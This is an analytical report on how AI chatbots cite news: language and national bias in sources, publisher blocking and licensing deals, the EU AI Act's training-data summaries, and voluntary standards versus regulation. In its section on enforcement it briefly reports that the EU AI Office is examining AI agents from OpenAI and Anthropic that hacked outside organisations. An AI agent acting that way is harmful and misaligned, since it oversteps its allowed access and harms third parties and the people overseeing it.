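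In Britain, IPPR found *The Guardian* in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, *The Telegraph* in 4%, GB News in 3%, *The Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. A reader who relied on ChatGPT would have seen little of the right-leaning press. But OpenAI has a contract with *The Guardian*, and other publishers may have blocked its crawlers, so these figures alone don't show a political preference.

### Questions in Hindi, sources in English

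Suzgun and colleagues offer the best evidence on the language of the sources chatbots cite. Over 14 days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day stories from six BBC services. Five of the services publish in languages other than English, yet nine of the ten most-cited websites were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia was cited most.

The chatbots answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly and between 89% and 91% in each of the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi-language outlet. In one case, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, but the chatbots found English pages that put the figure at 10% to 12%. The English figure may be right for another year or definition, but a reader would have had no hint that it didn't come from the BBC Hindi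 report.

Suzgun and colleagues ran their tests from servers in the United States, which may have biased the search results towards English. BBC Hindi also covers more local stories, which the chatbots did worse on in every language. Scores in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were within about two points of those in English, so asking in another language does not generally lower the score.

The BBC/EBU study suggests the same, but less precisely. Its finding about missing links compares 597 English answers with all 3,062 answers, including the English ones, which understates the gap between English and other languages. The Georgian broadcaster GPB reported that most answers "defaulted to widely available English-language summaries", even though its testers had asked for its own site.

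National sources can narrow an answer too. When Radio-Canada and Belgium's VRT asked about the main targets of Trump's trade war, Radio-Canada got Canada and Mexico as the answer and VRT got the European Union. The sources may explain the difference, because both testers had asked for their own broadcaster's reporting, which concentrates on what affects its audience. If so, each assistant presented a national angle as the whole story. To test this, somebody would have to ask one assistant the question in both languages without naming a source.

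Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked four models about 140 Canadian news articles with web search on. Only 52% of the answers linked to any Canadian website, and 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When the researchers asked for the outlet's name, the models gave one in 74% to 97% of cases, so AI companies could probably get their models to name Canadian sources more often without new technology.

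### Local questions, official answers

Searchable, which specialises in AI search visibility, asked five AI products about crime, planning, roads and other local matters in 100 British towns and cities. Waugh (2026), in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, reports that ChatGPT cited national newspapers (18.8%) almost as often as local ones (21.2%). Wales Online, in 18th place, was the only local title among its 20 most-cited news sources. Police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers about crime.

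A council's website is the right source for the date of a planning meeting, but a poor one for judging whether the council handled the application properly. Similarly, a police force is unlikely to publicise complaints against itself. An assistant that relies on official pages can be accurate on every point and still leave out the scrutiny that local reporters provide.

### What blocking does to the answers

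*The Guardian* and the BBC show how much access matters. In IPPR's test, the BBC received 41% of the news links in Google's AI Overviews and none in Gemini. Google makes both products, but at the time publishers could refuse only Gemini without harming their place in search. ChatGPT didn't cite the BBC either. OpenAI said it respected the BBC's choice to withhold its content, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*.

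Blocking is the most obvious explanation, though this isn't a controlled experiment, since the products differ in other ways and Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the 100 queries. Blocking didn't make Gemini's sources more varied. *The Guardian* accounted for 37% of its news links, nearly the BBC's share in AI Overviews.

Perplexity directed 31% of its news links to the BBC despite the BBC's block. According to Tobitt, the company says it works with other companies' crawlers and has updated its agreements so that they respect robots.txt. Ignoring the BBC's refusal gave readers access to Britain's most popular news outlet, and the campaign's principles do not resolve this trade-off between respecting a publisher's refusal and giving readers access to its journalism.

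Withholding articles doesn't keep their facts out of an answer. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet cited no BBC pages but correctly answered 90.4% of the questions drawn from BBC stories. Other sites had evidently reported most of the same facts. Bridgman and Owen found that when an article was paywalled, the models usually retrieved a free version of the story from another outlet. The publisher that did the original reporting may then get no visit or credit.

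A more serious worry is that unreliable sites will fill the gap. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that among sites with a robots.txt file, 60% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Those figures describe what assistants are allowed to use, though, and Yang's data on what they cite are more reassuring. For all three companies, about 90% or more of the news links that Yang could rate for quality went to high-quality outlets.

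The sourcing was worse in answers about the 2026 American midterm elections. NewsGuard tested seven chatbots and found that 48.2% of 168 answers cited partisan sites made to look like local newspapers, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. In a separate NPR test, ChatGPT cited a network of such sites in 19 answers, about half of the total. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that one site in the network, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate for Congress. When NPR asked which candidates in his district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed him first and cited the *Beacon*.

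Neither test shows that blocking caused this. Some districts may have little reporting on their candidates, which would make a site that publishes only candidate coverage easy to find.

The BBC/EBU study also suggests that blocking alone does not explain every weak source. The broadcasters lifted their blocks for the test, but ChatGPT and Copilot still cited a Czech site that the country's military intelligence had linked to Russian disinformation, and assistants cited ARD's user forums instead of its articles. However, the blocks were lifted only temporarily, and search indexes may not have included every page by then.

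Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers were from Wikipedia. The EBU and BBC suggest that OpenAI may have avoided Radio-Canada's articles because its parent company is one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI, but they say the lawsuit's effect isn't known. Ukraine's Suspilne also complained that the assistants had used Wikipedia more than 40 times.

### What deals do to the answers

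OpenAI said in 2024 that its publishing partners wouldn't automatically get priority in search. When a writer for Poynter (2024) asked ChatGPT's new search feature for news from three Florida cities, it returned results from the *New York Post*, *The Sun*, *People* and two property blogs, but none from the state's largest newspapers. The owners of all three national titles had deals with OpenAI.

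Press Ranger and OtterlyAI also found an advantage for OpenAI's partners, using a much larger sample than that one-person test. They matched 129.3 million citations across seven AI platforms to produce the 48% gap that Abu-Fadel reported. Their count doesn't show whether the deals caused the gap. *The Guardian* was the top news source on both ChatGPT and Gemini, and its contract with OpenAI can't explain its rank on Gemini.

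A fairer test would compare how often ChatGPT cites the same publisher before and after it signs an agreement. OpenAI's November 2026 deal with the owner of *Le Figaro* makes this possible, if somebody recorded how often ChatGPT cited the paper beforehand.

Collective licensing could reduce the conflict between consent and plurality. Publishers would still give permission, but small ones wouldn't each need to attract an offer from an AI company. IPPR wants such agreements to cover a wide range of outlets. SPUR, a group working on a shared licensing framework, has the BBC, the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian* among its founders, according to the Reuters Institute. These publishers need help least, so SPUR's effect on plurality depends largely on whether local papers can join on the same terms.

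### Who decides which news is trusted

The EBU and BBC want regulators to consider the "prominence and findability" of trusted public service content in AI assistants. They have a reasonable case, because public broadcasters are the most trusted news source in most of the European markets the EBU looked at, and the assistants in the BBC/EBU study cited Reddit threads and an eBay listing even when testers had asked for a broadcaster's own reporting.

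Public trust is a crude basis for choosing sources. An assistant can't use it to judge who has the best report on a particular story, and a new outlet can't have earned much of it. In three of the EBU's 33 markets, public broadcasters aren't the most trusted source. A government that controlled its country's broadcaster would also benefit from a rule that favoured that broadcaster.

Commercial publishers have a more immediate objection. Sarah Lester, editor of the *Manchester Evening News*, had 28 journalists covering the 2025 attack on the city's Heaton Park Synagogue, but said their work appeared on page eight of Google. *Manchester Evening News editor says Google AI summaries hurt local journalism* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Lester blames the BBC's local expansion as well as Google's AI summaries for the pressure on local publishers. Prominence for the BBC would probably add to that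 pressure. The campaign represents both sides of this dispute, which may be why its plurality principle is so vague.

AI assistants could use independent ratings instead of favouring a type of broadcaster. NewsGuard, which sells such ratings, announced in May 2026 that they now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses. But the scores Yang used, which other researchers had compiled from several lists, didn't cover 512 of the 1,795 news sites that the models had cited. Excluding unrated sites shuts out new local papers, but an assistant that treats them like any other source may cite sites like the *Kalamazoo Beacon*.

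A test based on conduct would be fairer to small outlets. An assistant could check whether a site names its owner and editor, corrects its mistakes and covers more than one candidate. A two-person newspaper could pass, but the *Beacon* would fail because NPR couldn't find out who runs it. Someone would still have to verify this information, because a fake newspaper can invent an editor.

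## What AI companies should disclose and who should make them

Many disputes between publishers and AI companies drag on because only the companies have, or could easily collect, the information that would settle them. Newspapers can't tell whether their archives were used to train a model, readers can't see which pages an assistant fetched but did not use, and possibly nobody knows how often Gemini now gets the news wrong in Lithuanian. The campaign could have specified this information in its fifth principle, on transparency and dialogue, but there it asks only for open engagement.

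| What companies could disclose | Who would use it | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Content used in training | Publishers checking that a company respected their refusal; researchers looking for gaps in the data | Summaries under EU law, mostly vague |
| Pages retrieved for answers | Readers checking a claim; publishers working out what their reporting is worth | The links in each answer, which may be incomplete |
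| Error rates for news, by language and market | Readers choosing an assistant; businesses building on a model; regulators | Occasional tests by journalists and researchers |
| Payments to publishers | Small publishers preparing to negotiate; journalists asking for a share | A few figures, mostly from press reports |

### Reasons for secrecy

OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's. *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), from the European think tank Open Future, attributes the change to competition. A rival that knew the exact mix of books, code and news could imitate it, which is a fair reason to hide the proportions. But publishers need a list of the websites used, and that list alone would reveal much less.

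Lawsuits are probably a stronger motive, because a company that lists a newspaper's site gives evidence to the newspaper's lawyers. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, searched the summaries that companies publish under EU law for the sources at issue in current training lawsuits and reported finding none of them (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). A publisher that sues can ask the court for training records, but a local paper usually can't afford to sue.

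Each publisher mainly wants to know about its own site, and a search box would let it check. This would also meet any objection from companies that nobody would read a list of billions of pages. The European Commission similarly recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain for training.

A company could reasonably worry that a log matching retrieved pages to questions might reveal what its users had asked. It might also fear that spammers would use the log to learn how its search works. Monthly totals for each publisher would largely avoid both problems. Britain's competition authority already makes Google give publishers figures on how people engage with their content in AI search features, though the rule doesn't cover ChatGPT.

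Google or Microsoft could afford to measure and publish error rates, though cost would be the usual objection. To measure a true error rate of 20% to within three percentage points, a company would need about 680 graded answers (1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.03²), and more if several answers shared a question. Doing this for each of the 14 languages in the BBC/EBU study would take roughly 9,600 answers per assistant. If a journalist needed two hours for each answer, grading them would occupy about 11 people for a year, which a broadcaster would struggle to pay for.

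A company that grades itself can also choose easy questions, and the BBC/EBU study showed how much that choice matters. The first company to publish honest figures would look worse than a rival that published none. Both are reasons for outsiders to set the questions and for all the companies to publish at the same time.

Publishers help keep AI companies' payments secret, since they sign the same confidential contracts. The Commission asks for very little about licensed data, reasoning that the rights holders are parties to the agreements. That reasoning holds for News Corp, but not for a small publisher that wants to know what News Corp got before naming its own price. An AI company could publish its total payments to news organisations in each country and the number of recipients. These figures would not reveal the value of any single contract, except in countries where only one publisher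 had a deal.

### The broadcasters' standard

If companies published error rates, they would need a common definition of an error. The toolkit that accompanied the BBC/EBU study is the news industry's most detailed attempt at one. According to the EBU and BBC, a good answer is accurate, gives the necessary context, separates opinion from fact, and is clear about its sources. Context includes the level of certainty, so an answer that states a forecast as a fact fails even if the forecast later comes true.

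The toolkit then lists 38 ways to go wrong, 14 of them to do with sources. The list is most useful for diagnosis, as these answers from the broadcasters' tests show:

- **Out-of-date information (entry 1.3).** Copilot told CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden hadn't joined. It had accurately relayed a CBC article from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024. The remedy is to fetch newer articles, or at least to check their dates.
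- **Misleading speaker attribution (2.3).** ChatGPT told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that Volodymyr Zelensky had called the Ukraine minerals deal "balanced and fair". The words were Yulia Svyrydenko's, then Ukraine's economy minister, and the article ChatGPT cited credited her correctly. Here the search had worked and the model made the mistake while writing.
- **Breach of journalistic ethics (7.3).** ChatGPT named a young victim in a Norwegian court case. Norwegian outlets had generally withheld the name because of the victim's age. A more accurate model wouldn't solve this, because the name may well have been right.

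A single overall error rate would count each of these as one fault and tell an engineer nothing about what to fix.

The toolkit is less ready for use as a public standard. The Norwegian example depends on Norway's press code, and journalists in another country might have printed the name. The EBU and BBC accept that whether a source has adequate editorial control is "inherently a question of judgement", and they don't present the list as definitive. They also give no weights for different faults and no rules for choosing questions, so two companies could both say they followed the toolkit and publish figures that can't be compared.

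### What companies must publish in Europe

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, in which companies have to name large public datasets and their own crawlers, describe their other sources, and say which of three very broad ranges the amount of text falls into.

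According to a footnote, companies should list the top 10% of scraped domain names by amount of content, in the form "example.com". Smaller companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000. A big crawl covers millions of domains, many of them tiny, so a regional newspaper with 20 years of articles online would probably make the list.

The form doesn't require companies to list individual articles, the exact mix of sources or the terms of licences. It also leaves out anything an assistant fetches through retrieval, because the Act refers only to "training". This is a serious gap for a campaign about current news. The Commission concedes that fetched material may significantly influence answers, and lets companies describe it voluntarily.

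OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text (words and parts of words), that OpenAI designed GPTBot to obey robots.txt, and that OpenAI used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The summary doesn't specify which editions of the archive OpenAI used, so a newspaper editor can't tell which ones to search for her paper.

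OpenAI's summary lists categories such as "community and general-interest sites, and region-specific portals" instead of domain names. The word "news" doesn't appear anywhere. Asked whether it has commercial licences from rights holders, OpenAI ticks "Other" rather than yes or no, and mentions "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. It says its crawling began in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, and doesn't explain how. The sentence on private data from third parties matches the one in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* except for the model's name.

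OpenAI could defend the missing list by citing the Commission's wording. In the main text of the notice, the Commission asks for the top domains "in a summarised narrative form", and it clearly asks for names only in the footnote. Other companies also seem to have read the notice leniently, since AIAL found in August 2026 that none had said which websites it crawled.

By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries and graded 64. All of OpenAI's and Anthropic's graded summaries got D+ for usefulness, while Google's got C. Apertus, a Swiss public-interest model, and the models of the French company Pleias got A+. AIAL campaigns for fuller disclosure, so it may be a strict marker, but the peer-reviewed *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out its method. The good grades show that a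 company can fill in the form properly, though they don't prove that OpenAI could comply as easily as a small developer with simpler data.

AIAL also lists 46 models, 14 of them Google's, that seem to need a summary but for which it found none. Perplexity is on none of AIAL's lists, and its product relies on fetching pages, which the summaries don't have to cover.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares such rules to nutrition labels on food and argues that they often miss their aims because their designers pay too little attention to research on which disclosures work. The editor's experience fits that criticism, since she still doesn't know whether OpenAI used her newspaper, even though the company completed a seven-page form.

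### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, access models for evaluation and order corrections, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

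These powers are of limited use to publishers. The AI Office can tell a company that it filled in the summary badly but, according to the Commission's notice, it won't check whether the company used particular works. The Act also doesn't require general-purpose models to report the news accurately, so the office has no rule to enforce when an assistant misquotes a broadcaster.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened a complaint tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. AIAL, citing the news site Euractiv, says the office is investigating whether companies have met the duty to publish summaries. But the most prominent early case concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI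 and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said its requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. With that case to handle, the office may take a while to address missing domain names.

### Labels, which can bind newsrooms too

Article 50 of the same Act, which has applied since the same day, covers telling people that they are talking to a machine or that a machine made what they are reading. It is separate from the rules on training summaries, and it can bind news outlets as well as AI companies.

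The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) explains that whether an outlet must disclose AI-generated text that informs the public depends on how it organises editorial oversight and responsibility. A newspaper that uses software to write and publish reports of council votes must say so, unless an editor reviews them first and the paper takes editorial responsibility for them.

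In June 2026, the EBU and groups representing private broadcasters asked the Commission to narrow its draft definition of a deepfake, which they said would force them to label large amounts of harmless material. An EBU lawyer said in the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) that if warnings are everywhere, "people will stop noticing them". An AI company could make the same sensible point about warnings under its answers, yet the EBU and BBC want developers to do more to highlight likely errors.

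Labelling an answer as machine-written wouldn't meet the campaign's demands, because readers still wouldn't know whether the answer is true or which outlet did the reporting.

### What the talks have produced

Besides labels, the EBU and BBC asked AI companies in October 2025 for a formal dialogue on shared standards and for citations "in an agreed format". More than a year later, the talks appear to have produced no shared standard, joint pilot or published error rates. Companies may have fixed problems privately after a broadcaster complained, but neither side has publicised any such fixes.

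The public record is limited. The EBU's *AI Forum 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in Brussels that March where members and industry speakers discussed how broadcasters use AI. Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, urged them to be careful in dealing with technology companies. The EBU's account mentions no agreement with those companies.

The dialogue has had some value, since OpenAI's training programme with WAN-IFRA has reached many newsrooms and some publishers have contracts. Those arrangements help newsrooms use AI or earn money from it, but they don't let anyone check whether the assistants are getting better.

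The EU's rule on training data summaries allows a rare comparison of what AI companies disclose before and after a requirement can be enforced. Companies had to publish the summaries from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't punish anyone for ignoring the rule until a year later. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI and Google released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in 2025 with only brief descriptions of their data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), published by the website Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published proper summaries in March 2026. By the first week of enforcement, AIAL had found 39 summaries, including some from OpenAI and Google, and the number doubled over the next four months.

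Some of that increase comes from new models and from summaries of old ones. Still, the timing suggests that the prospect of fines persuaded companies that had not complied when the legal duty carried no fines. A request from broadcasters has even less force because it creates no legal duty. The grades also show that a company required to write something can write very little, so the threat of a fine needs a precise rule as well.

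### The July 2026 statement

At the Geneva side event on 6 or 7 July, the EBU wanted AI companies to face what Advanced Television called "concrete, and enforceable accountability" for how accurately their products report the news. That sounds like a change of policy from the campaign's launch, when the organisers said they weren't blaming anybody.

The shift was less abrupt than it sounds, because the EBU had been inviting dialogue and lobbying at the same time. By July the lobbying was more prominent. The foreword to the BBC/EBU study had already called industry-led solutions "preferable" while urging regulators to act, and EBU members were lobbying for enforcement of existing laws before the campaign's official launch. In February 2026, the EBU's *Deepfake scams hurt everyone, but Big Tech platforms don't care* said that platforms "must comply or be held accountable". That demand concerned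 fraudulent advertisements that imitate journalists, a problem few expect friendly dialogue to solve.

In Geneva, the EBU formally asked for public service media to be recognised as a "trust anchor". This request was also much milder than the EBU's rhetoric and would impose nothing on OpenAI or Google. The most demanding request came from 5Rights Foundation, a children's charity, which wanted developers to show before release that AI systems affecting children are safe, accurate and effective. The EBU did not ask for the same burden of proof for news, although it could have.

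The statement also did not come from the campaign. The EBU's partners at the event were 5Rights, Fondation Abeona and the Global Trust Challenge, rather than WAN-IFRA and FIPP.

The UN was an odd place to seek enforcement because its dialogue on AI cannot impose fines. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists global AI divides, capacity, human rights, children and international cooperation as the recurring themes. The GFMD, a network of organisations that support journalism, complained that journalism seemed "largely missing" from the dialogue.

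### Who would judge the answers

The one large advantage of voluntary standards over law is that they keep governments from deciding what counts as accurate news. One of the 30 questions in the BBC/EBU study was whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator. If a law had required accurate answers in 2025, a Hungarian regulator might have had to judge the answers to that question while Orbán was prime minister.

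The danger extends beyond Hungary. When Radio-Canada asked Copilot how Donald Trump had worked out his tariffs, it repeated the White House's explanation as fact. The broadcaster's journalist marked this as a fault because several economists had refuted the explanation. An official who answered to the White House might have judged the same response accurate.

Critics already make a similar complaint about the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *EU 'disregards censorship concerns' in review of online policing law* (2025), in the conservative-leaning Brussels Signal, reports their fear that the law pushes platforms to intervene more against speech. The Commission says the law's risk assessments are meant to protect fundamental rights. Whoever is right about platforms, an AI company that faced fines for wrong answers would have good reason to refuse political questions or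 repeat whatever the authorities had said.

Voluntary standards can also move faster than regulation. The Commission could not fine companies until a year after the summary duty began, and companies replaced several generations of models in that time. A working group of editors and engineers could agree on a citation format in weeks, if both sides wanted one.

Voluntary agreement is difficult because the companies' interests differ. Perplexity did best in the BBC/EBU study and Gemini did worst, so Perplexity had a reason to support a published ranking and Google had a strong reason to oppose it. A law would bind both companies. It could also overcome the trade secrets objection, because a company can show a regulator training records that it wouldn't show a competitor.

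EU DisinfoLab, which researches disinformation, warns that many EU countries lack the national bodies that should oversee the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. This affects rules that depend on national authorities more than it affects the training summaries, which the Commission supervises itself.

The case for legal duties is strongest where nobody has to judge whether a story is true. Many of the toolkit's entries can be checked just by comparing two documents. An official of any political persuasion can check whether a link opens, whether quoted words appear in the cited article, and whether the article attributes them to the same speaker. Other entries, such as missing viewpoints or unsuitable sources, require editorial judgement, so a state shouldn't fine companies over them.

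A workable law could therefore require companies to meet a standard for links and quotations, but only to publish their results on everything else. Independent testers would choose the questions and keep them secret until the test. Some of them would need to come from outside the news industry, because the toolkit is based on public broadcasters' own idea of good journalism, and an assistant shouldn't score lower just for disagreeing with the BBC.
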